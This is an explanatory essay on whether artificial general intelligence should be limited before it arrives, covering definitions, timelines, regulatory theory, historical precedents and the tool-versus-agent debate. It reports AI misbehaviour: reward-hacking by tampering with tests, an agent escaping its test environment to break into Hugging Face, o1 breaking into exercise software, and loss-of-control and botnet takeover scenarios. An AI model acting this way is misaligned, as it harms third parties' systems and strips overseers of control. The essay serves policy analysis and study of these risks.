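# Artificial general intelligence as tool or existential risk: setting limits before it arrives

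## What AGI means and why it is called both a tool and a threat

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can do. Definitions differ on how much of that work a system must manage, and how well. Superintelligence goes further and refers to AI substantially better than humans at all or nearly all intellectual tasks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the leading developers, openly pursue AGI. People in the industry expect it to speed up science and help cure diseases, but some of the same people warn that it could escape human control and, at worst, end human life. People therefore disagree over whether governments and companies should limit the technology before it exists.

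Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technologies. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's article, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote.

### How frontier models work

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Today's frontier models are large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values called weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network predicts the next fragment of a word in a passage of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Over trillions of repetitions, the network learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, since all of these help to predict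 text. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, a grader scores the attempts, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers don't program the resulting abilities by hand, and they discover many of them only when they test the model.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common approximation for pretraining is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of weights and D the number of text fragments. A model with one trillion weights and 20 trillion fragments therefore needs about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Rule-makers like the figure because a developer can work it out before training starts. It also tracks ability fairly well. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the developer Anthropic,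 points out that more than a decade of evidence supports the scaling laws linking computing power to general ability (Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*). But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, counts four drivers of progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, extra computation while the model works on an answer, and better software around the model. The last two can raise a system's ability without adding to its training compute.

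That surrounding software, which engineers call a harness or scaffold, also turns a model into an agent. A model on its own converts an input into an output. A harness gives the model a goal and runs it in a loop, in which the model picks an action such as opening a web page or running a program, receives the result and picks the next action, without a person approving each one. Tool AI, by contrast, answers or assists while people choose the goals and take the actions. People disagree about whether a general system can remain a tool in this sense.

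An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. For example, if a model is rewarded in training whenever its code passes a set of tests, it can earn the reward by writing correct code or by tampering with the tests, and training strengthens whichever behaviour was rewarded. In a chatbot, misalignment may lead to a bad answer, but an agent with the same flaw and access to a company's servers can do a lot of damage before anyone checks.

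Recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which then do the same. Part of this loop is already in place, since models now write most of the code at the major AI companies, as Amodei notes. It is harder to know how much each generation speeds up the next, which determines how much warning people would have before AI systems become too advanced for them to supervise.

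### Three definitions of AGI

*Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), also from Google DeepMind, is the best-known attempt to make the term measurable. It classifies systems by generality (narrow or general) and performance, rather than setting a single threshold for AGI. Performance has five levels above "no AI": Emerging (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human), Competent (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), Expert (90th percentile), Exceptional (99th percentile) and Superhuman (better than everyone). A general system earns a level when it reaches that standard on most cognitive tasks. Physical skills are not required, and a system that could do the work qualifies even if nobody has deployed it. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as "Emerging AGI".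 They thought "Competent AGI" matched most earlier uses of the term, and that reaching it might bring rapid social change.

Two criticisms of the grid matter for regulation. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that it treats generality as all or nothing and proposed five degrees instead. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the choice of tests and any later revision of the levels still depend on the laboratory that wrote them. A regulator who adopted the scale would be using a standard written by one of the companies being assessed.

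Legg, a co-author of the Levels paper, now uses a simpler scale. "Minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. "Full AGI" covers the entire range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories or symphonies. Superintelligence goes beyond full AGI (The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*).

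Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, reserves "AGI" for something close to Legg's full version. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that he means all the cognitive capabilities humans have, including those of Einstein and Mozart. The system must be able to come up with a deep new conjecture as well as solve one. He would also include physical skill. He uses "superintelligence" for abilities beyond any human brain, such as thinking in 14 dimensions. Hassabis has also proposed an "Einstein Test", in which developers train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

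The definitions differ largely in which humans they use for comparison: a typical person for Legg's minimal AGI, the median skilled adult for Competent AGI, and the greatest minds in history for Hassabis. An agent that drafts contracts, keeps accounts and repairs software as well as an ordinary professional might meet the Levels paper's standard and Legg's but fall far short of Hassabis's.

### One model, several verdicts

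These differences became publicly visible with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the model qualifies as AGI, saying, "I think we're there." *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he was relying on a company definition of AGI as systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI's charter defines AGI differently, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The claim is unproven by that definition, because OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, a test built from real occupational tasks, as EconoTimes (2026) noted.

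Others applied different standards. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed that AGI had arrived. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales doubted that Astra matched all human cognitive capabilities and expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra cannot, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the model impressive but did not think its benchmark success proved it was AGI. In October, Hassabis still placed AGI two to three years away, which implies that Astra did not meet his standard.

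Test scores did not settle whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is AGI. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules the system must work out for itself. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep (ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). With a harness adapted to OpenAI's system, it scored 99.9%. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, saw real progress in the results but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

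If a statute requires a licence for "artificial general intelligence", a developer has needed one since September 2026 on Brockman's reading of the term, but may not need one for years on Hassabis's. Replacing the term with a test score only partly solves the problem, because under a threshold of 90% on ARC-AGI-3, Astra is exempt with one harness and covered with the other. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its tools, because that is what people will use, though they accept that the measured intelligence then depends on the harness. A drafter who follows this recommendation also has to specify the harness, probably the strongest one available.

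Companies have had the same difficulty defining AGI in their contracts. An earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft made certain terms depend on the arrival of AGI. By September 2026, Brockman had said the word no longer triggered anything and called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). If two firms with a strong incentive to define the term preferred to drop it, a legislature has reason to name specific abilities instead.

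### The promise and the danger

The hopeful view of AGI starts with a shortage of skilled researchers. There are too few good biologists, so work on most diseases is delayed. If software can do the work of a first-rate researcher, developers can run thousands of copies of it at once, creating what Amodei calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expects more drug candidates with larger effects and fewer side effects, successful treatments for diseases that have never had one, entirely new forms of therapy, and very fast economic growth. Hassabis wants to apply AGI to fundamental physics first, and he thinks curing cancer involves hard problems but no insurmountable ones.

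This has yet to be shown in patients. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that grew out of DeepMind in 2021, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 and was still preparing for its first human trials in October, according to the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026) in *从"三到五年"到"两到三年"，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现*. By Amodei's figures, a drug candidate typically spends seven or eight years in the regulatory pipeline, so one that entered it today would reach patients in about 2034 unless regulators change their procedures.

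People who call AGI a threat point to the same abilities. They worry about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They see three main ways AGI could lead to either outcome.

Loss of control is the risk most specific to AI. Even without malice, a misaligned agent that plans better than its supervisors has reason to avoid correction, which would stop it from reaching its goal. *Artificial General Intelligence*, an older opinion piece on the OECD's AI policy site, argues more starkly that people are unlikely to be able to control an AGI once it appears, and that a system that improves itself may move too fast for anyone to switch it off. Researchers disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

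An AI system can be misused without being misaligned. A system that does exactly what its user wants is dangerous when the user wants to attack a power grid or make a pathogen, because it provides expertise that most attackers lack. This risk already exists in cybersecurity. Amodei cites Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, as proof that frontier models endanger critical infrastructure, and he thinks biological risks may soon follow. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and blocked the most advanced functions in both released versions.

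Another concern is concentration of power, in which a government or company uses obedient AI to entrench itself. Until now, anyone seizing power has needed soldiers, officials and informers, some of whom may refuse. Amodei describes an automated drone army that carries out unlawful orders and a surveillance system that infers every citizen's private views from available data. Either could be in place before courts or parliaments had time to respond.

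Some critics reject the premise behind both the hopes and the fears about AGI. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, regards AGI as a promise too vague and distant to check, one that keeps investment flowing and makes democratic regulation look obsolete. His point about vagueness remains convincing after the Astra episode, but his doubts about technical feasibility are weaker given what models have done since.

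### What models can do, and how soon AGI may come

Within ten days in November 2026, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the prime numbers, along with proofs separating major classes of algebraic complexity and a series of results in combinatorics. A 16-year-old student generated some of these results with an AI pipeline on her laptop (VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026)). People still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. This matters under Hassabis's definition of AGI because a human posed the Riemann hypothesis, while the AI systems helped prove it.

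Legg put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50%, with full AGI three to six years later, The Decoder reported. In January 2026 Hassabis predicted AGI in five to ten years, but in October he shortened that to two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029 (Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). Hassabis now expects his demanding version of AGI earlier than Legg's timetable implies, so they disagree about timing as well as definitions.

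In spring 2026, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters gave a very different answer, with a median date for AGI of 2050, according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. Part of the gap comes from the panel's strict definition, which requires a system to outperform the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. The forecasters' habits may explain some of the rest. When Todd scored predictions against the previous 18 months of progress, superforecasters, people with the best records in geopolitical forecasting, had underestimated AI the most. Company leaders had been only a little too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18. Applying that ratio to Hassabis's two to three years gives a range from late 2028 to 2035, though a ratio drawn from such short forecasts may not hold for longer ones.

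## Deciding whether to set limits before AGI arrives

If AGI arrives between late 2028 and 2035, governments have two to nine years to decide whether to limit it beforehand. Legislators who act now have to guess what a system nobody has built will be able to do. If they wait, they will know more, but by then companies and public services may depend on the technology, and its owners will have more money and influence to oppose limits.

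### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the best-known account of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can easily change its course, but they don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), quote his conclusion that by the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Collingridge called this later condition entrenchment. In 1900, for example, a city could have restricted cars with little trouble, but hardly anyone foresaw smog or sprawling suburbs. By 1970 people knew about the smog, but many of them needed cars because they lived miles from work.

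Collingridge thought control was possible. He advised choosing decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply, and keeping several technical options open so that none becomes indispensable. He identified long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure as features that make a technology hard to correct, and found them in nuclear power, high-rise housing, big irrigation schemes and the space shuttle. Frontier AI has most of these features too, since a developer commits billions of dollars to data centres and specialised chips before anyone knows what the resulting model will do. Competition makes correction even harder, because rivals try to get ahead using the same approach and neglect the alternatives.

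*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) describes how AI could become locked in. Investors pay for infrastructure, which makes more capable models possible, and the expectation of productivity gains brings in further investment, whether or not the gains have appeared. On this account, AI is becoming entrenched well before AGI exists. Even if a limit set in 2027 came early relative to AGI, the industry building it might already be harder to limit.

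Collingridge's approach relies on trial and error, so mistakes must be survivable. It suits a chatbot that gives bad legal advice, but not loss of control, where the first serious mistake might leave nobody able to correct it. His test of whether mistakes can be corrected also applies to limits. A government can lift an unnecessary restriction, whereas a developer may be unable to recall a system that has copied itself elsewhere. This is a reason to favor limits when in doubt, but not a decisive one, because a licensing agency acquires staff, a budget and defenders, and may outlive its purpose.

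Societies have managed technological risks better than the dilemma suggests. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson separates how much a society knows about a risk from how much control it has over the source, and finds that strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. Nobody could reliably calculate the risk of a nuclear accident, but there were few plants, competent organisations ran them, and people dreaded an accident so much that hardly anyone opposed strict controls in principle. The United States has had one large-scale commercial reactor failure, at Three Mile Island in 1979, and its radiation is projected to cause no deaths.

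Parson, writing years before ChatGPT, put AI among the technologies that are harder to regulate because their names cover so many different activities. Rules aimed at the name cover the wrong things and are easy to evade. The dispute over whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI supports his view. Where waiting for better knowledge is too dangerous, he recommends imposing controls before the evidence would normally justify them, and letting technically competent bodies tighten, loosen or redraw them as they learn. He accepts that this moves some authority from elected legislatures to experts.

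### The pacing problem and the precautionary principle

Lawyers describe a related "pacing problem", in which technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. (The term is separate from recent proposals for "pacing" AI, which would slow the improvement of frontier models.) According to the encyclopedia article *Collingridge dilemma*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer considers the dilemma a restatement of the pacing problem that also implies a remedy, which is to control new technologies while they are young.

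The European Union's AI Act shows how far regulation can lag behind AI development. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021 without any rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, legislators added a chapter on such models during the negotiations, and its obligations took effect in August 2025, more than four years after the proposal.

A legislature that works at this speed and waits for proof of danger could easily pass its law after AGI has arrived. The gap between law and technology may also be widening. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. But the lag is also an argument against detailed early rules, since the Commission's early draft missed the technology that mattered most. The pacing problem therefore supports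 the kind of law Parson describes, which gives a regulator powers in advance and leaves the specifics open.

People use the name "precautionary principle" for two different rules for acting under uncertainty. Under the weak form, which governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Under the strong form, which a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists set out in the Wingspread Statement of 1998, anyone who proposes a risky activity must prove it is safe.

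When applied to AGI, the weak form of the precautionary principle rules out the common argument that governments should do nothing until someone proves that loss of control will happen. It supports measures that impose little burden relative to the danger, such as incident reporting and outside testing, but it doesn't settle whether a slowdown or a ban would be cost-effective. The strong form amounts to a ban, because nobody can prove a system safe before it exists, and a developer who builds it to test it has already taken the risk.

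The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, because regulation has dangers of its own. A ban on AGI might leave diseases uncured or hand the technology to a government that ignores the ban, and nobody can prove that it won't. Sunstein did defend a narrower rule for risks that are catastrophic and irreversible. Extinction is the clearest case. A delay is easier to reverse, though not for the people who die while waiting for a cure. Even the narrower rule is useful only to people who already think the chance of catastrophe is more than negligible, and much of the disagreement is about whether it is.

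### Three precedents

The 1975 Asilomar conference is the example scientists cite most often. In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, combined DNA from a cancer-causing monkey virus with DNA from a common gut bacterium. He planned to put the combined DNA back into the bacterium, but stopped when another scientist raised concerns. A year later, researchers had a method for combining DNA from any two organisms. In July 1974 a committee Berg chaired called for a voluntary moratorium on two types of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one type gave bacteria resistance genes they did not already have, and the other linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria.

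Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, reports that everyone kept to the moratorium until scientists met at Asilomar, in California, the following February. They knew very little about the danger. Many called the concerns speculative, and assessing them took expertise in several fields that most participants probably lacked. Support was broad, but James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who had signed the call for a moratorium, changed his mind and voted against the conference's final document, as did Stanley Cohen and Joshua Lederberg. The conference replaced the moratorium with safety guidelines. The US National Institutes of Health made these a condition of funding, and other researchers followed them voluntarily. The guidelines became looser as new information emerged, and by 2015 they placed few constraints on the research.

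The Asilomar organisers kept the agenda narrow by leaving out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans. The participants also wanted to get back to work. Alexander Capron recalls in WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* that they were "mostly worked up about how exciting it will be to do the work". *Trust in Science* describes a similar process for the gene-editing technique CRISPR, which began with informal talks and led to a published call for a ban on certain uses and then a larger conference. Nobody knows whether Asilomar prevented a disaster, and Parson notes that the quiet years that followed can be read as good management or as luck.

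States knew much more about blinding lasers. Armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, doctors understood what a beam does to a retina, and by the early 1990s the United States and China were developing weapons that could blind soldiers. The International Committee of the Red Cross collected medical evidence and campaigned for a ban. The United States dropped its opposition in 1995, and that October states adopted a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It prohibits lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness and forbids their transfer. It does not cover lasers that blind people incidentally, such as in an attack on the enemy's optical equipment. More than 100 states have joined. The protocol has no inspection system, yet there has been no confirmed case since of an army using a purpose-built blinding laser in battle.

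The Baruch Plan failed even though the danger of atomic weapons was already clear. In June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mining onwards. Inspectors would look for violations, and no permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted atomic weapons banned and existing bombs destroyed before controls began. The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

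Better knowledge of the danger did not make agreement more likely in these cases. The negotiators of 1946 failed even though they had photographs of two ruined cities, while the biologists of 1974 reached agreement with little more than a worry to go on. How much each side had to give up seems to have mattered more. Berg's committee asked a small profession to postpone a few experiments, and the blinding-laser protocol had armies give up a marginal weapon but let them keep their rangefinders. Baruch asked the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and renounce the bomb while the United States, for the time being, kept its own.

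AGI resembles recombinant DNA in that few organisations can do the work and nobody has observed the worst outcome. In 2015 Grace judged that AI risk was more novel than the risk from recombinant DNA, and that AI researchers rarely led efforts against it. The second judgement is out of date, now that the head of a frontier laboratory is calling for a slowdown. But private investors pay for most frontier AI, so no single public funder can impose guidelines as the National Institutes of Health did for recombinant DNA. AGI resembles the atomic bomb in that great powers are competing and each expects an advantage from getting there first. Three cases are limited evidence, but they favour prohibiting specific acts over controlling a whole technology.

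### From the 2023 pause letter to the Hugging Face incident

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The signatories wanted the laboratories and independent experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No major laboratory paused, no government imposed a moratorium, and Elon Musk, who had signed, announced his own AI company that July.

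Amodei thinks the idea "made little sense back then", because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, so researchers could not study those dangers in them. He compares the attempt to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show such behaviour, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. He therefore wants to slow development without halting it.

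In Collingridge's terms, Amodei is arguing that we now understand the technology while we can still control it. He is probably right about what researchers can learn from current models, but a pause could have been used for more than alignment research. The signatories also wanted outside experts to audit the laboratories, and such institutions take years to build. Amodei now wants independent evaluators working inside every frontier company, and laboratories could have started preparing for that in 2023 without an advanced model to study. He also has a commercial interest in the timing. Anthropic trailed OpenAI in 2023 and is now among the leaders, and he expects a coordinated slowdown to spare developers from "sacrificing commercial advantage".

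His main evidence is an incident that became public in July 2026. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that an autonomous agent powered by OpenAI models escaped its test environment while working on a cybersecurity benchmark and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented". Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to the task, which nobody had asked them to attack. No one was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

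Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the agent had not gone rogue, but had done what it was asked to do and cheated. This fairly corrects headlines that suggested a rebellion, but it isn't very reassuring. The behaviour was still misaligned, because OpenAI did not intend its agents to break into another company's systems.

The incident is good evidence that developers cannot yet contain their agents reliably. Amodei says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same misalignment could take over the entire internet through a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would require the agents' abilities to grow faster than both alignment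 research and the defences of everyone else's computers. An opponent of early limits could also point out that a developer made a small mistake, disclosed it and gave the whole industry a chance to learn, which is how Collingridge thought control should work, but this argument assumes that the next mistake will also be small.

### Resilience as the alternative

In April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the leading alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which also transformed society. They expect AI's largest effects to take decades, because companies need time to turn new methods into products and organisations need more time to adopt them. They see AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic measures.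 If they are right, they argue, interventions designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse, since the real problems would be familiar ones such as inequality. Narayanan summarises the advice in slides of the same title as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion."

The May 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute paper *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* develops a case against early restrictions. It considers an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it responds to undemonstrated harm, burdens toolmakers for what malicious users might do, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The paper doesn't rule out such measures, but it requires strong justification for them. Nuclear nonproliferation has taken a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it was enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium.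 The paper argues that AI has no equivalent bottleneck and that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. A government determined to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to license model releases and restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One breakthrough that made training cheap could then undo the effort.

Kapoor and Narayanan would put the effort into resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. In the early years of the internet, self-spreading programs caused billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds could take down major websites. The lasting defence came from developers, who patched their software faster, paid people to report flaws and built automated bug-finding tools that were free for both attackers and defenders, rather than from restricting access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan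 recommend guarding against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker uses AI. They cite past US restrictions on exporting encryption software as a cautionary example. The government even opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

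This case is strong for misuse but weaker for loss of control, which the May essay hardly discusses. Two months later, an agent that had escaped from its own developer's tests attacked Hugging Face. Restricting who could use the model would not have helped, nor would waiting for a release before acting. Better defences at Hugging Face might have stopped it. But defenders need time to find and repair weaknesses, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves describe the US federal government as poor at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires. They also accept that evaluations before release could give defenders longer to prepare. A modest slowdown could do the same, so it could support resilience instead of competing with it.

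The position had shifted somewhat by November. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They sort opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles between a new capability and its effects on society. Many AI chief executives take the potential seriously and overlook the obstacles. So do some of the industry's strongest critics, who treat slower progress in capabilities as the main protection. Others rely on the obstacles and want to preserve existing institutions. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both seriously and reform the institutions. If clinical trials delay new drugs, for instance, they would ask how to make testing faster and more efficient. They grant that slowing change can provide valuable time, but oppose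 preserving the status quo for its own sake.

The most direct reply is that recursive self-improvement will overwhelm such obstacles. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that a self-improvement loop will begin within two to ten years and end with models so capable that current assumptions about what AI cannot do will no longer matter. Even without such a leap, many of the obstacles restrain only people who follow the rules. The clinical trials that delay a medicine would not delay an agent that has escaped onto the internet. Kapoor and Narayanan accept the equivalent point about misuse, since an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology.

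Amodei says AI self-improvement is already speeding up progress across the industry. Kapoor and colleagues, however, report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers produced by frontier agents, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. Both could be right, because AI can write code and run experiments for human researchers long before it can carry out a good research project alone. There will be more time for institutional reform if open-ended research remains difficult for AI, but if it doesn't, a government that has waited for proof may have only months to respond.

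### The argument from present harms

AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, objects to centring the debate on AGI. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously, but they think AGI draws attention away from existing systems, which need it more urgently. The problems they cite include algorithmic discrimination, election misinformation, the working conditions of people who train AI, and the effect of data centres on nearby communities.

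Müller and Spielkamp accuse both enthusiasts and pessimists of treating AGI as inevitable, so that every other policy has to fit around it. They also distrust calculations of extinction risk in which researchers poll experts about an unprecedented event, treat the answers as probabilities, and multiply them by the number of people who might ever live. With enough future people in the sum, even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs any present injustice. The exercise looks neutral because nearly everyone opposes extinction, yet it pushes aside harder political questions about power and rights. Müller and Spielkamp add that this focus on extinction suits AI companies, which can fund safety research on a distant catastrophe while avoiding accountability for what their products do now. They note that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to safety research focused on alignment.

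The criticism of the arithmetic is good, but the case for early limits doesn't depend on that arithmetic. Someone who gives no weight to future generations can still want AI agents to stay inside their test environments, because the people at risk are alive today. The objection to inevitability helps the supporters of limits. If AGI is one policy outcome among others, "that may be promoted or avoided", as Müller and Spielkamp put it, then a legislature is free to avoid it. On the claim that AGI crowds out work on present harms, Müller and Spielkamp show where some of the money and influence went, but not that work on discrimination or labour conditions would otherwise have received it.

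Some measures would help address both the current harms of AI and the risk of losing control of it. *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards* (Wray, 2026) cites Stanford University's count of documented AI incidents, which rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. Part of the increase may come from wider use and better reporting. A legal duty to report incidents would give AlgorithmWatch more of the evidence it wants about current products and give regulators earlier warning of agents that escape control. But a treaty against superintelligence would do nothing for a job applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring algorithm, and a parliament with time for only one AI bill would have to choose which problem to address.

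## Judging whether AGI can be kept as a tool

Legislators who want to act before AGI arrives have to decide what to prevent. The least burdensome limit would forbid AI that acts on its own and permit AI that only gives advice. A biologist could ask for the most promising drug candidates, but a person would still decide which ones to test and on whom. This limit makes sense only if a very capable AI can remain a tool, and if its users will accept the delay of making decisions themselves.

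### Tool AI and the pressure to build agents

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed tool AI in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that wanted to build a safe superintelligent agent. His argument, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, begins with the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. It plans routes far better than Karnofsky can, but it gains nothing if he follows its advice, so it has no reason to trick him.

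Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. A tool then displays that action, its likely consequences and the alternatives, whereas an agent carries the action out. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can build a tool by leaving out the instructions to act. Karnofsky expected AGI to work as a tool because almost all software already did. He also thought a tool AGI could help researchers work out how to make agents safe.

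The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen collected objections to this proposal and added new ones in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. One of the older objections, from the philosopher Stuart Armstrong, is that a program's summary of its plan may leave out the most important consequence. A plan to end a famine has thousands of consequences, and the program has to select a few for a person to read. In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong adds that the best plan will use its owner's resources as effectively as possible, including the AI itself. A planning tool may therefore correctly recommend that its owner put it in charge.

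Gwern's economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If people account for a share h of the time a job takes, speeding up everything else can make the job at most 1/h times faster. Suppose a report takes ten hours, nine for the software and one for the person who checks it. Software that runs a hundred times faster cuts the total to about 65 minutes, 60 of which go to checking. As the AI improves, checking takes up a larger share of the total time, so the AI's owner has more to gain by removing the checker.

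The human checker may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, including misclicks. Human players now mostly prepare openings.

Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because a system learns faster when it can choose which data to study, how long to work on a problem and what to look up. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo reached professional strength by learning to predict human moves from a fixed set of games, but it became superhuman only by playing against itself. An agent can also do anything a tool can, by limiting itself to giving answers, so with enough training the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

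Developers have since moved in the direction Gwern predicted. A frontier model fresh from pretraining is close to Karnofsky's tool, but most developers now turn it into an agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the Singularity Institute's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* in 2012, and Nate Soares now argue that engineers cannot keep AI docile just by wishing it so. In *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, they say that training for effectiveness makes models behave more like agents, and that developers want agents because customers do. They cite OpenAI's o1 as an example. When the target server failed to start in a 2024 hacking exercise, the model got into the software that managed the exercise, launched a new copy of the target and made it print the answer.

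Companies have built agents under laws that treat them the same as tools, so the spread of agents doesn't show that a legal distinction would fail. Gwern lists regulation among the things that could slow or stop their adoption. Karnofsky's separation also still partly holds, because the harness is a separate program that somebody chooses to run. But frontier models lack the transparency he expected. An engineer can inspect the score Google Maps calculates for each route, but nobody can read a frontier model's reasons directly from its weights. A person who approves the model's advice may not know how the model arrived at it.

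### Aguirre's three-property test

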